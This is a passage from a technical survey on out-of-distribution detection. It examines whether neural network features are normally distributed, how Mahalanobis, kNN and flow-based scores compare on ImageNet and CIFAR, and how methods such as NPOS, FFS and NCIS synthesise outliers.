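Even if each feature of a class is normally distributed, the features may not be jointly normal. *Exploiting Stability-Plasticity Asymmetry in Pretrained Detectors for Incremental Object Detection* (2025) supports its normal model with histograms of selected features from two classes. But if one feature is normal with mean zero and a second is the first multiplied by a random sign, both have bell-shaped histograms even though the points lie on two crossing lines.

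If the features are jointly normal, their squared Mahalanobis distance follows a chi-squared distribution, so checking for that distribution tests all the features together. *Gaussian Latent Representations for Uncertainty Estimation using Mahalanobis Distance in Deep Classifiers* (2023) uses this test to compare an ordinary classifier with MAPLE, a training method that clusters features with the X-means algorithm. MAPLE reduced the average gap between the observed and predicted quantiles by more than half. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that subgroups survive inside a class, but the comparison does not show how many subgroups ordinary networks contain. MAPLE also changes the training, so the improvement may not come from the clusters alone.

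### What can a UMAP plot show?

Many papers use two-dimensional maps of the features to argue for or against the assumption that they are normally distributed. UMAP, a popular method, links each point to its nearest neighbours, then arranges the points on a plane by pulling linked points together and pushing others apart. t-SNE, an older method, works similarly.

Du and colleagues point to a UMAP plot of ten PASCAL VOC classes when they introduce the normal assumption in VOS. Karzanov and Detyniecki use a UMAP plot of their own network's features to question that assumption. Some of the clusters look round and others elongated, which they say may indicate that sampling from Gaussian tails misses the structure of the features. Even if both plots are accurate, neither establishes whether the features are normally distributed. Groups can be well separated without being normal, and a normal distribution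 can itself be elongated, since its contours can be any ellipsoid.

The maps also distort the shapes that both arguments rely on. *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP* (2025) shows that the pull between linked points can increase the distance between them as well as reduce it. *EmbedOR* (2025) reports that UMAP drastically separates some points that were close together in the original data. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) reports that changing a single t-SNE setting can make the same data look like separate clusters or connected ones.

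In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025), UMAP produced nearly the same picture for a real biological dataset and for an artificial one whose points were all almost equally far apart. In another of its experiments, tiny changes to the positions of 200 exactly equidistant points led to very different pictures. A perfectly normal class in 1,024 dimensions is close to that unstable case, because its members are all about 45 standard deviations apart, give or take one.

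*Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) uses a t-SNE map with fitted ellipses instead of a formal normality test because, with large samples and many features, a standard test can reject normality for deviations too small to matter. That reason is sound, but an ellipse can be drawn around any cloud of points, whether or not the points are normally distributed. A better approach is to measure the size of the deviation in the original features, as Müller and Hein do.

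### Does training pull features towards the class means?

There is a theoretical reason to expect compact classes. For an image of class $y$ with features $x$, the usual training loss is $-\log P(y\mid x)$. If $w_k$ is the classifier's weight vector for class $k$, the loss pushes the features in the direction

$$\sum_{k\ne y}P(k\mid x)\,(w_y-w_k).$$

The features therefore move towards their own class's weight vector and away from those of classes the network might confuse with it. The gradient never reaches zero, because no predicted probability reaches exactly 1, and it is largest for the images that are hardest to classify.

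Kim and Yoon list four changes that make up neural collapse, the pattern that appears late in training:

1. The features of each class shrink towards their mean.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and equally far apart. With $C$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is $-1/(C-1)$, which gives an angle of about 96° for ten classes.
3. The classifier's weight vectors line up with the class means.
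4. The classifier simply chooses the class with the nearest mean.

Lampel and colleagues cite a 2021 proof that this arrangement is optimal in a simplified model where features can take any values. Real networks rarely reach it. Kim and Yoon note that it requires training long after the network fits every training image, and that the second change needs at least $C-1$ features. A ViT-B with 768 features therefore can't reach this arrangement on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

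The loss also has no direct effect on many feature directions. With ten classes, the differences between weight vectors span at most nine directions, so a network with 512 features has at least 503 such directions. Penalties on large weights may shrink the variation there, but nothing in the loss makes it normally distributed.

Neural collapse reduces the spread of a class's features but doesn't determine the shape of their distribution. Lampel and colleagues train a classifier on random draws from a normal distribution around each class centre. As the classes shrink, these draws would all land on the centres, so the researchers add a constant to the variances.

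They do not expect the classes in an arbitrary trained network to be normally distributed, so they add a penalty that pulls features towards their class centre to make the Gaussian model approximately true. They also avoid features taken immediately after a ReLU, a common step that replaces negative values with zero, because a class centred near zero can't then spread evenly in both directions.

### Activations in language models

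Measurements on language models give mixed results, partly because they describe different things. A histogram of the thousands of entries in one activation vector shows how values vary within that vector, but a detector depends on how the whole vector varies across inputs of the same class. The histogram could follow a bell curve even if every input produced the same vector.

*Sliding Networks* (2026) reports measurements of the first kind for a small language model. Entries in the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and updates, were close to normal, with an excess kurtosis of −0.1. Inside the first block, the excess kurtosis was between 29 and 79.

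*Expected Attention* (2025) describes the hidden states of several larger models as mostly single-peaked and roughly normal, with a few extreme outliers. *RDQ* (2026), however, reports that 27 of the 32 layers of LLaMA-3-8B failed a normality test, though it also lists six that passed, which would leave 26 failures. One of the failing layers had two peaks.

The lengths of residual-stream vectors seem to vary less than those of SwinV2-B's features. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found tightly concentrated lengths in seven models. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured almost 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in each of its models, and in the four main ones, lengths within a layer varied by up to 16.5% in the first three layers and by 1.7% to 8.5% after that. Scaling these vectors to length one would probably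 change them less than it would change SwinV2-B's features. But similar lengths don't show that the vectors are normally distributed, since any distribution on a sphere around the origin produces vectors of equal length.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) comes closest to testing whether features are normally distributed within each class. It groups inputs by concept and examines each neuron's activations within a group. In a Llama model, the average skewness and kurtosis were close to those of a normal distribution. The paper's normality test is much weaker evidence, because it allows a gap of up to 10 percentage points between the observed and normal cumulative distributions. A uniform distribution has a gap of about 6 points, and a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom has a gap of about 9, so both would pass. The measurements also treat one neuron at a time, so they don't show how neurons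 vary together.

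## Does a more flexible density model give better scores?

In a comparison of 44 ImageNet networks, a more flexible model gave worse scores, even though the features of real networks are often heavy-tailed and unequal in spread, which should favour a model that assumes less about their shape. Müller and Hein measured a mean FPR95 of 48.9% for k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) distance, which assumes no shape, and 42.5% for the Mahalanobis distance. One likely reason is that flexible models need more data than a single class provides. Even unlimited data would not guarantee good scores, because a perfectly accurate density can still rank inputs badly.

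### What each replacement still assumes

The smallest change is to give each class its own covariance matrix. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti et al., 2023) does this and scores an input by its density under the mixture of all the classes. Each class then has its own spread and orientation, but it still has one centre and elliptical contours. A Gaussian mixture with several components per class allows several centres, though the user has to choose how many. Müller and Hein note that Gaussian mixtures have worked on small datasets with changes to the network's training, but have so far not worked as an add-on for existing ImageNet networks.

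In a von Mises–Fisher model, the density of a feature vector $x$ scaled to length one is proportional to $\exp(\kappa\,\mu_c^\top x)$, where $\mu_c$ is the mean direction of class $c$ and a larger $\kappa$ means a tighter class. The contours are circles around the mean direction, so the model is the counterpart of a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction. If all classes share one $\kappa$, the most likely class is the one whose mean direction makes the smallest angle with the input. A mixture of prototypes gives each class several mean directions.

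The normal distribution also belongs to the exponential families, whose densities have the earlier form $g(x)\exp(w_c^\top x+a_c)$. *ConjNorm* (Peng et al., 2024) builds class densities from Bregman divergences, distance-like functions that include the squared distance, and searches for the one that suits the dataset. A Bregman divergence from a fixed centre is convex, so the points within a given divergence of the centre form a solid region. The contours can be less elliptical, but they still cannot exclude a gap in the middle of a class.

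A normalising flow can bend the contours much further. It learns an invertible map $f$ from the data to a simple distribution, which *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) gives as typically a standard normal one. The density of an input is then

$$p(x)=p_z(f(x))\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|,$$

where $p_z$ is the normal density and the determinant measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. Flows can work on features as well as on pixels. *Distributional Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) applies one to a network's feature map to find unfamiliar regions of an image.

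kNN distance does without a density formula. Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale all feature vectors to length one and score a new input by its distance to the $k$-th closest training point. It still assumes that a step of a given length matters equally in every direction.

### The two-cluster class again

The earlier class with clusters at −4 and +4, each with a standard deviation of 1, shows what these models can fix. The table gives scores at the empty midpoint and at a cluster centre, along with the FPR95 for an unknown class that is centred on the midpoint and has the same standard deviation as a cluster. The kNN rows assume 1,000 training points.

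| Score | At the midpoint | At a cluster centre | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0 | 0.97 | Almost 100% |
| Density of a two-component mixture | 0.00013 | 0.20 | 4% |
| kNN distance, *k* = 10 | 1.67 | 0.025 | About 5% |
| kNN distance, *k* = 600 | 4.25 | 7.16 | Almost 100% |

The mixture and the 10-neighbour distance both detect the gap. A separate covariance for each class would not help, because the Gaussian for this class already has the right variance but is still centred on the gap.

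With *k* = 600, kNN distance fails in the same way as the Mahalanobis distance. Each cluster has only 500 points, so the 600th neighbour of a cluster centre lies in the other cluster, eight units away. The 600th neighbour of the midpoint is only about four units away, so the midpoint is scored as more familiar than either centre. Müller and Hein follow Sun and colleagues in using *k* = 1,000 on ImageNet, where a class has about 1,300 training images. If such a class formed two equal clusters, each would have about 650 images, and the gap between them could again be scored as more familiar than their centres, unless images from other classes were closer.

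### The price of estimating a shape

A full covariance matrix for 1,024 features has 524,800 free parameters. A matrix shared by all classes can use all 1.28 million ImageNet training images, but a separate matrix for each class can use only about 1,300. The smallest ImageNet classes have fewer than 1,024 images, so their matrices have no inverse.

Even 1,300 images give a poor estimate of a class's covariance matrix. Suppose the class is normally distributed with a variance of 1 in every direction. The estimated variances along the matrix's principal directions will range from about 0.013 to 3.6. With the pooled data, they would range only from 0.94 to 1.06. The directions with the smallest estimates contribute far too much to the Mahalanobis distance, so new members of the class will have squared distances about 4.7 times too large on average.

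The damage comes from extra noise, because a few dozen directions with badly underestimated variance can dominate the sum. Multiplying every distance by 4.7 would not change the ranking. For example, an unknown class might have the same centre as the known class and a spread 10% larger in every direction. A threshold that accepts 95% of the known class would accept fewer than 1% of the unknown class with the true covariance, but about 37% with a covariance estimated from 1,300 images. A covariance matrix shared across classes would have to be quite wrong about a class to do as much harm.

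Nearest-neighbour methods don't require a covariance matrix, but they need many points nearby. In $m$ dimensions, halving the typical distance to the nearest neighbour takes about $2^m$ times as much data. In a normally distributed class with 1,024 features and 1,300 images, two members are typically about 45 standard deviations apart, and a member's nearest neighbour is still about 42 away. The neighbourhood covers most of the class, so it gives little information about local shape.

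For a class of any shape, the average squared distance from a point $x$ to the members is exactly the squared distance to the class mean, $\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2$, plus the total variance of the class. When *k* is large enough to include most of a class, kNN distance should roughly follow this average, so it depends mostly on the distance to the class mean. In practice, the kNN score, which assumes no class shape, may behave much like a score that assumes a spherical class.

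### Subtracting what the classes have in common

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, made the score more selective without making the density more flexible. They fit one extra normal distribution to the whole training set, ignoring the labels, and subtract the squared distance to it:

$$\mathrm{RMD}_c(x)=d_c^2(x)-d_0^2(x).$$

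Here $d_c^2$ is the usual squared Mahalanobis distance to class $c$, and $d_0^2$ is the squared distance under the extra distribution. The relative Mahalanobis distance is the smallest value of $d_c^2 - d_0^2$ over all classes. Up to constants, it compares how likely the input is under its most likely class with how likely it is under the training data as a whole.

Ren and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as near-OOD data. The OOD images had clearly larger distances only in the 120 directions with the most variance. The remaining directions hardly distinguished the two datasets but contributed a large part of the total distance. In a simulation where only one feature differed between ID and OOD data, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 83% and the relative version 100%. A shift of eight standard deviations in one of 1,024 features would be obvious from that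 feature alone, but it adds only 64 to the squared distance, which has a standard deviation of about 45 by chance. This again gives an AUROC of 83%.

The subtraction works because the covariance of the whole training set is the shared covariance plus the covariance of the class means. Once the features are rescaled to have equal variance within classes, the two distances agree in every direction along which the class means coincide, so those directions cancel. With ten classes and 512 features, at most nine directions remain, and the score cannot detect an input that is unusual only in the other 503.

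The class scores depend on the same few directions, which may explain why the relative distance performed much like the highest class probability on the networks Ren and colleagues trained from scratch.

| ID data, OOD data | Mahalanobis AUROC | Relative Mahalanobis AUROC | Highest class probability AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 74.9% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 88.5% | 89.7% | 89.3% |
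| Known and unknown genomic sequences | 53.1% | 69.0% | 66.5% |

The relative distance was also steadier during training. As the genomics network trained from step 50,000 to step 500,000, its test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, but the AUROC of the plain Mahalanobis distance fell from 66.2% to 53.1%. That of the relative distance rose with the accuracy and then levelled off. With a large vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, however, the plain distance scored higher, at 94.4% against 93.1%. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already removed most of the unhelpful features.

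They also replaced the normal distributions with flows fitted to the same CIFAR-100 features. The class flows alone had an AUROC of 76.1%, barely above the normal model's 74.9%. Subtracting a background flow raised this to 78.3%, still below the 81.0% for two normal distributions. In this test, the subtraction helped more than using a more flexible model, though the flows had only one layer and deeper ones might do better.

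### Forty-four ImageNet networks

Müller and Hein compared these scores on the same 44 networks, with five OOD collections. The table gives the mean FPR95. "Length one" means they scaled every feature vector to unit length, which kNN distance also requires.

| Score | All five collections | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture, length one | 56.3% | 65.3% | 50.3% |
| kNN distance, length one | 48.9% | 69.5% | 35.1% |
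| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 62.5% | 29.1% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 58.8% | 30.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, length one | 38.9% | 53.3% | 29.3% |
| Mahalanobis, length one | 34.9% | 52.9% | 23.0% |

The relative distance did better than the plain distance on near-OOD images but slightly worse on far-OOD images, as expected if it ignores some of the directions in which unusual images differ most. After scaling, it was no longer better than the plain distance, even on near-OOD images.

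kNN distance beat the plain Mahalanobis distance on nine of the 44 networks. Most of the nine were networks that scaling also helped a great deal, so kNN's advantage there may come from the scaling that it includes. The scaled Mahalanobis distance beat kNN on all 44. kNN fell furthest behind on two vision transformers trained with augreg, whose features are unusually close to the normal model. On the base-sized one it had an FPR95 of 54.3%, against 25.7% for the plain Mahalanobis distance. Müller and Hein used *k* = 1,000 throughout, so a smaller value might have narrowed these gaps.

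Müller and Hein also tested a score that uses only the angle between an input's features and one reference vector per class, much like a von Mises–Fisher model with a shared $\kappa$. Its FPR95 on NINCO alone averages 53.1% over the 44 networks, compared with 61.5% for kNN and 42.9% for the scaled Mahalanobis distance. All three ignore the length of the feature vector, but only the scaled Mahalanobis distance adjusts for how much the features vary in each direction, which may be what kNN lacks. Its shared covariance is wrong in detail, but seems to lower FPR95 by about ten points compared with the angle-only score.

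The Gaussian mixture did worst of all, perhaps because its covariances are hard to estimate. On near-OOD images it was the best method for only two networks, the tiny and small versions of EVA02. These have only 192 and 384 features, which may have helped by making the covariances easier to estimate, but the mixture had no such advantage on other networks of the same size.

Flexible scores look better on small datasets. On CIFAR-100, averaged over eight networks, kNN distance had an FPR95 of 50.9%, slightly lower than the plain Mahalanobis distance at 52.5%, though scaling lowered the Mahalanobis result to 44.1%. When Kim and Yoon tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, kNN had the highest AUROC of any method, 91.8%, compared with 90.8% for the scaled Mahalanobis distance.

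Kim and Yoon's own detector, MahaVar, keeps the shared covariance and the scaling, but uses an input's distances to all the classes. Its score, where higher means more familiar, is

$$S(x)=-\min_c d_c^2(x)+\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_c\!\left[d_c^2(x)\right].$$

Suppose there are ten classes and two inputs, each at a squared distance of 10 from its nearest class. The first input is at a squared distance of 100 from each of the other nine classes, and the second is at 60. The nearest distance can't separate the two inputs, but the variance of the ten squared distances can, since it is 729 for the first and 225 for the second. Kim and Yoon found that ID images tend to resemble the first input, close to one class and far from all the rest.

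Averaged over three ImageNet networks, MahaVar had an FPR95 of 44.7%, compared with 47.4% for the scaled Mahalanobis distance, 62.9% for the plain one and 63.1% for kNN. The variance alone does poorly, with an FPR95 of 88.9%. The weight $\alpha$ also needs tuning, and Kim and Yoon chose it with validation images from OpenImage-O, which also supplies one of the five test sets. This overlap probably matters little, because a version without $\alpha$ had a slightly better FPR95 on the only network they report it for, 40.0% against 41.3%. The gain in AUROC was about 1.2 points on two of the networks but only 0.3 on ViT-B, which has too few features for 1,000 equally spaced class means.

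### When the right density gives the wrong ranking

All of these scores treat low density as a sign of an unfamiliar input. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that this assumption can fail completely for models of whole images. They trained Glow, a normalising flow, on the pixels of CIFAR-10 and measured densities in bits per dimension, where lower means more likely. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46, while SVHN photographs of house numbers, which the model had never seen, averaged 2.39. Because this difference adds up over an image's 3,072 pixel values, the model typically gave a house number a density about 10<sup>994</sup> times higher than a CIFAR-10 test image.

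The same failure occurred with two other kinds of generative model, and with clothing as ID data and handwritten digits as OOD data. Averaging five flows did not help. In the reverse experiment, a flow trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 higher densities than SVHN. Images of a single colour had the highest densities, at 0.59 bits per dimension. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports the same failure for Glow, and finds it strongest when the training images are more complex than the OOD images.

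Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to variance. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have similar average pixel values, but SVHN's pixel values vary less, so its images lie inside the region that CIFAR-10 covers, closer to the middle. This explanation comes from a rough approximation to a restricted kind of flow, which predicts a higher density for SVHN whatever the flow's parameters. The approximation also predicts that moving pixels towards mid-grey should raise the density of any image, and the density did rise in practice.

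The effect can occur without any fitting error. Suppose ID data have 1,024 features and follow a standard normal distribution, and the detector uses this exact distribution. OOD inputs have the same mean, but their standard deviation is 0.9. Their squared distances from the mean average 829 instead of 1,024, so their density under the ID distribution is typically about 10<sup>42</sup> times higher. The AUROC is 0.04%, because almost every OOD input has a higher density than almost every ID input. A more flexible density model could not improve this result, since the detector already uses the true ID density.

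### Checking for typical density

Since draws from a high-dimensional normal distribution almost never come near its dense centre, a typicality test rejects inputs whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually low. As Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, set it out, a group of $N$ inputs passes if

$$\left|H+\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(x_n)\right|\le\epsilon,$$

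where $H$, the entropy, is the average of $-\log p$ over ID data and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance.

For single inputs from the standard normal distribution above, a two-sided rule that accepts 95% of ID data would accept squared distances between about 937 and 1,114. Only about 0.2% of the OOD inputs with the smaller spread would pass, whereas practically all of them pass the usual one-sided rule. A two-sided rule could also help a Mahalanobis detector reject plain black images. In the earlier example, a feature vector of zeros had a squared distance of 600, which is too small to be typical. Heavy-tailed features make this harder because their distances do not form a thin shell, so the lower limit would have to be looser.

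Typicality still depends on a single number. A vector with 32 in one entry and zeros in the other 1,023 has a squared distance of exactly 1,024, so it passes, although no real draw would look like it. To test more than the density, *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) maps each input back through a flow to the noise that would have produced it, then uses statistical tests to check whether that noise looks like a draw from a standard normal distribution. A test of the individual entries would reject the vector with a single 32.

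### Density depends on the coordinates

Some researchers blame the paradox on models that estimate the density badly. Le Lan and Dinh argue that it would persist even with perfect models, because a point's density depends on how the data are represented. Applying an invertible map $f$ to the data divides the density at each point by the factor by which $f$ stretches volume there. This can change the ranking of points by density, even though the underlying data are the same.

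For example, suppose we replace each value $x$ in the two-cluster class with the share of the class that lies below it. This transformation is invertible and spreads the values evenly between 0 and 1. A cluster centre was about 1,500 times denser than the midpoint in the original coordinates, but every point has the same density in the new ones, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can distinguish the two.

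Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable map can rank the points by density in almost any order. They also prove that a change of coordinates can swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier, even if the data follow a standard normal distribution both before and after the change. We therefore can't tell which inputs will look strange just from knowing that a flow maps the training data exactly to a normal distribution.

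Their most concrete example is an image of 15,625 coloured pixels. Nearly all are shades of black, about one in 1,000 is white, and about one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. (The paper prints the share of white pixels as 1001<sup>−3</sup>, but its densities match only if the share is 1/1001.) A viewer would call the white pixels the anomalies. But the black pixels are spread over 1,000 times as many shades as the white ones, so black and white have the same density. A density detector therefore rejects only the dark grey.

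This problem only partly affects the Mahalanobis distance. Rotating the features or changing their units stretches the space equally everywhere, so the ranking stays the same once the user refits the distribution. Changing units can alter the kNN ranking, however, because multiplying one feature by 100 would change the neighbours. A nonlinear change of coordinates can alter both rankings, and moving from one layer of a network to another generally involves such a change.

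A ratio of two densities avoids the problem because the same stretching factor divides both and cancels. The relative Mahalanobis distance is approximately such a ratio. Le Lan and Dinh prefer ratios for this reason, but point out that the user must then specify the background distribution, which amounts to guessing what anomalies look like. In their view, an ordinary density score also relies on a guess, that anomalies are spread evenly in whatever coordinates the data came in.

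### More recent replies

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) finds that typicality has much the same faults as density. One of its examples is a model that learns how common each breed of dog and cat is. If the dogs are divided among far more breeds, the model could make any dog look 100 times more unusual than any cat. The model would be accurate, but that accuracy would not help someone detect other kinds of animal.

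The same paper gives an example in which a worse density model is a better detector. The ID data follow a one-dimensional standard normal distribution, and the model is a normal distribution with an adjustable mean. A mean of zero fits the data exactly. But if all the OOD inputs lie to the right, the best detector has its mean infinitely far to the left, so that larger values always rank as more anomalous. When the OOD inputs are centred at 3 with a standard deviation of 1, the FPR95 is 15% for the correct model and 9% for the one with its mean infinitely far to the left. In the paper's experiments, models with very low likelihoods on ID test data were poor detectors, but among the other models, a higher likelihood did not reliably bring better detection.

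Other recent work keeps the generative model but uses more of the information inside it. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) argues that the usual fixes, including likelihood ratios and typicality, reduce an input to one or a few numbers. It instead keeps the response of every node in a density model built as a network of simpler distributions, but it judges batches of inputs, not single ones. In *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) track the path a speech sound takes as a flow maps it to the normal distribution. Scores based on the shape of that path detected mispronounced sounds better than likelihood did.

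The paradox may also mainly affect images. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) describes it as rare in tables of measurements. Network features fall between table columns and image pixels in number. There are hundreds or thousands of them, fewer than the pixels in most photographs, but in the standard normal example a 10% smaller spread was enough to reverse the ranking with 1,024 features.

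## How can outliers be synthesised without assuming a normal distribution?

Flexible density models did not beat the Mahalanobis distance as scores on ImageNet, but outlier synthesis needs points just outside the known classes, which a method can find without estimating the density well everywhere. VOS uses a fitted normal distribution to set both where its outliers start and how far out they go. Its successors change one or both of these, though most still use a normal distribution or a class mean at some step.

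The two-cluster class and the ring described earlier are useful tests. The clusters are centred at −4 and +4, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a good outlier is below −5.96, between −2.04 and 2.04, or above 5.96. The ring has an average radius of 10 and a radial standard deviation of 0.5, so good outliers lie just beyond its outer edge or in the hole just within its inner edge.

### Adding noise to isolated training points

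NPOS, a method by Tao and colleagues, builds on rejection sampling. Plain rejection sampling picks a training point at random, adds noise, and keeps the result only if the estimated density there is low. Most training points lie in dense regions, so this would reject nearly every draw. NPOS saves work by starting only from isolated training points.

1. Keep a queue of recent feature vectors for each class, as VOS does.
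2. Scale the vectors to length one and find each one's distance to its *k*-th nearest neighbour in the same queue.
3. Select the *m* vectors with the largest distances as boundary points.
4. Draw many candidates around each boundary point by adding normally distributed noise with the same variance in every direction.
5. Keep the candidate with the largest kNN distance.
6. Train a small network on the whole feature vector to separate these outliers from real features.

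For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the queues hold 600 vectors per class, *k* is 300, *m* is 200 and the noise variance is 0.1.

The noise is the part that remains Gaussian. It has the same spread in every direction, so it ignores the shape of the class around the boundary point. In 512 dimensions, a variance of 0.1 per direction moves a point by about 7.2 units. That is a small step for a feature vector of length 45 and a huge one for a vector of length one. (The NPOS formulas scale the vectors for the neighbour search but add the noise to unscaled features, so the effective step depends on how long a network's features are.)

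All the candidates lie at nearly the same distance from their boundary point, so step 5 mainly selects a direction. With 1,000 candidates, the best one moves only about 1 unit in any chosen outward direction, and the rest of its 7.2-unit displacement is in random directions perpendicular to it.

In the two-cluster class, the result depends heavily on *k*. If the queue holds 300 members of each cluster and *k* = 300, every member on the inner side of a cluster has a kNN distance of about 4, while a member on the outer side has a kNN distance roughly equal to its distance from zero. The 200 boundary points are therefore all on the outer sides, beyond about ±4.4, and NPOS never reaches the gap between the clusters.

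With *k* = 50, about half of the boundary points are on the inner sides. In one dimension, the most isolated candidate lies about 1 unit from its boundary point, so a boundary point at 2.5 produces an outlier near 1.5. Nearly all of the inner outliers land in the intended region, between −2.04 and 2.04. NPOS can then train the network to reject points in the gap, which VOS could not do in this example.

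The ring is harder because points on its outer side are farther from the rest of the class. With *k* = 300, NPOS selects only points with a radius above about 10.2. With *k* = 50, roughly 18 of the 200 boundary points are on the inner side, and a smaller *k* would make the split more even. A large *k* makes NPOS behave as if the class had a single centre, even though it never computes a mean.

NPOS also measures isolation only within a class, so an outlier of one class can land among the members of another. When Tao and colleagues measured isolation across all classes instead, detection performance was similar.

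### Drawing outliers from a flow

In *Normalizing Flow based Feature Synthesis for Outlier-Aware Object Detection*, Kumar, Šegvić and colleagues (2023) introduced Flow Feature Synthesis (FFS) for the same task as VOS, mainly because of the overlap between classes. FFS uses one normalising flow for the features of all the known classes together, so a low density means that a point is unlikely under the whole training set.

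1. Train the flow $f$ on the features of known objects, so that their images under $f$ follow a standard normal distribution.
2. Draw a few hundred vectors $z$ from that normal distribution.
3. Map each one back to feature space with $g=f^{-1}(z)$.
4. Compute the density of each $g$, including the factor by which the flow stretches the space there, and keep the least likely.
5. Train the detector to give this outlier a high energy and real objects a low one.

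The flow still uses a normal distribution as its base, the simple distribution that it maps to feature space. FFS draws from the whole base, not just its tails. If the flow stretched space equally everywhere, the least likely of 200 draws in 1,024 dimensions would be only about 6% farther from the base's centre than a typical draw. But real flows stretch some regions more than others, so a draw from near the middle of the base can still produce the least likely feature vector.

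Kumar and colleagues train the flow and the detector together. One part of the loss makes real features likely under the flow, while the outlier loss pushes samples selected from the flow away from real features. The flow therefore isn't a pure density model, so its samples might differ from the real data even if it were infinitely flexible.

They also tried making outliers by moving flow samples toward lower density until their average log-density matched that of the least likely real object. This worked less well than keeping the least likely draws. They think this is because outliers close to the boundary don't cover enough of the space beyond it.

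### Why a flow struggles with gaps and holes

The flow in FFS, whose base distribution covers all of space, has the same limit as the map in NCIS. Both are continuous and invertible, so they can't split a shape or make a hole in it.

For two clusters in one dimension, this follows from the intermediate value theorem. If the inverse map sends one draw to −4 and another to +4, it must send some draw between them to 0. For a ring, a closed loop that runs once around it has a matching loop in the base, which can shrink to a point without leaving the base. Mapping each stage of the shrinking back to feature space pulls the loop across the ring's hole, so the hole must contain mapped points too.

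No flow can therefore exactly reproduce a class whose gap or hole has zero density. The tails of the two test classes leave a tiny density everywhere, so an exact map exists for each class, but it needs extreme stretching.

The map from the normal distribution to the class must stretch space by a factor of $e^8$, or nearly 3,000, at the midpoint between the two clusters, compared with about 1.6 at the cluster centres. For the ring, the part of the hole within radius 8 contains about three in 100,000 members of the class. A disc containing the same share of the normal distribution has a radius of 0.008, so the map must enlarge it a thousandfold in every direction.

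FFS would handle both shapes well if its flow modelled the data's density exactly. For the two-cluster class, the least likely of 200 draws would be equally likely to land in the gap between the clusters, near ±1.2, or beyond their outer edges, near ±6.8. For the ring, it would land near radius 8.6 or 11.4.

A real network would probably stretch the gap too little and leave a bridge of excess density between the clusters. A detector that scores points by density would wrongly accept points on the bridge, but the bridge could help outlier synthesis. Suppose it holds 1% of the flow's draws, spread evenly from −2 to 2. The density there is 0.0025, which is lower than the density at most draws from the clusters' tails. The least likely of 200 draws would come from the bridge about two-thirds of the time, so a detector trained on these outliers would learn to reject points in the gap.

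### Straightening each class

NCIS also draws from a normal distribution and maps the draws back, but it works with vectors that control an image generator. Doorenbos and colleagues use Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that turns random noise into an image step by step, guided by a text prompt. The generator receives the prompt as a list of vectors, and NCIS searches for new vectors that lie just outside a class.

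1. For each training image, start from the vector for the class name and adjust it for three steps, so that the generator becomes more likely to reproduce that image.
2. Train an invertible network that moves these vectors so that, for each class, a chosen set of output coordinates is close to zero.
3. Fit a normal distribution to the outputs of each class, with its own mean and covariance, and add a constant to the variances.
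4. Draw a vector with low likelihood from this distribution.
5. Run the network backwards to recover a vector for the generator.
6. Put that vector in the prompt where the class name would go, and generate an image.

The resulting images serve as outliers when training the classifier, with the same kind of energy loss as in VOS.

Step 2 would have a useless solution if the network could simply shrink everything towards zero. The network therefore preserves volume, so it can only squeeze a class in one direction by lengthening it in another. It alternates rotations with layers that split a vector into two halves, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and compute

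$$y_1=x_1+t(x_2,c),\qquad y_2=x_2,$$

where $t$ is a small neural network and $c$ is the class. Such a layer slides the first half by an amount that depends on the second, like pushing a deck of cards sideways. It is easy to invert, since subtracting $t(x_2,c)$ restores $x_1$.

For example, suppose a curved class has coordinates $u$ and $v$, where $u$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 7, and $v=u^2/10$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The points form a crescent with its mean at (0, 4.9), where there is almost no data. An ordinary normal fit has a standard deviation of about 7 in both directions and no correlation, so its contours are nearly circular and the empty point (0, 4.9) gets the best possible score. A single layer that subtracts $u^2/10$ from $v$ turns the crescent into a straight band. The point (0, 4.9) doesn't move, but it now lies 9.8 standard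 deviations from the centre of the band.

The straightened class is still modelled as a normal distribution, which has one peak. Because the network preserves volume, the density at each original point equals the normal density at the matching straightened point, so the fitted density also has exactly one peak, however much the network bends the space. FFS can do better in principle because uneven stretching can produce several peaks. When Kumar and colleagues compared four kinds of flow, the two that stretch space equally everywhere did worse than the other two.

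In one dimension, the only continuous maps that preserve length are shifts and reflections, so NCIS could do no more than fit one normal distribution to the two-cluster class. With more dimensions, it can join the clusters with a thin strip and place outliers on either side of the strip.

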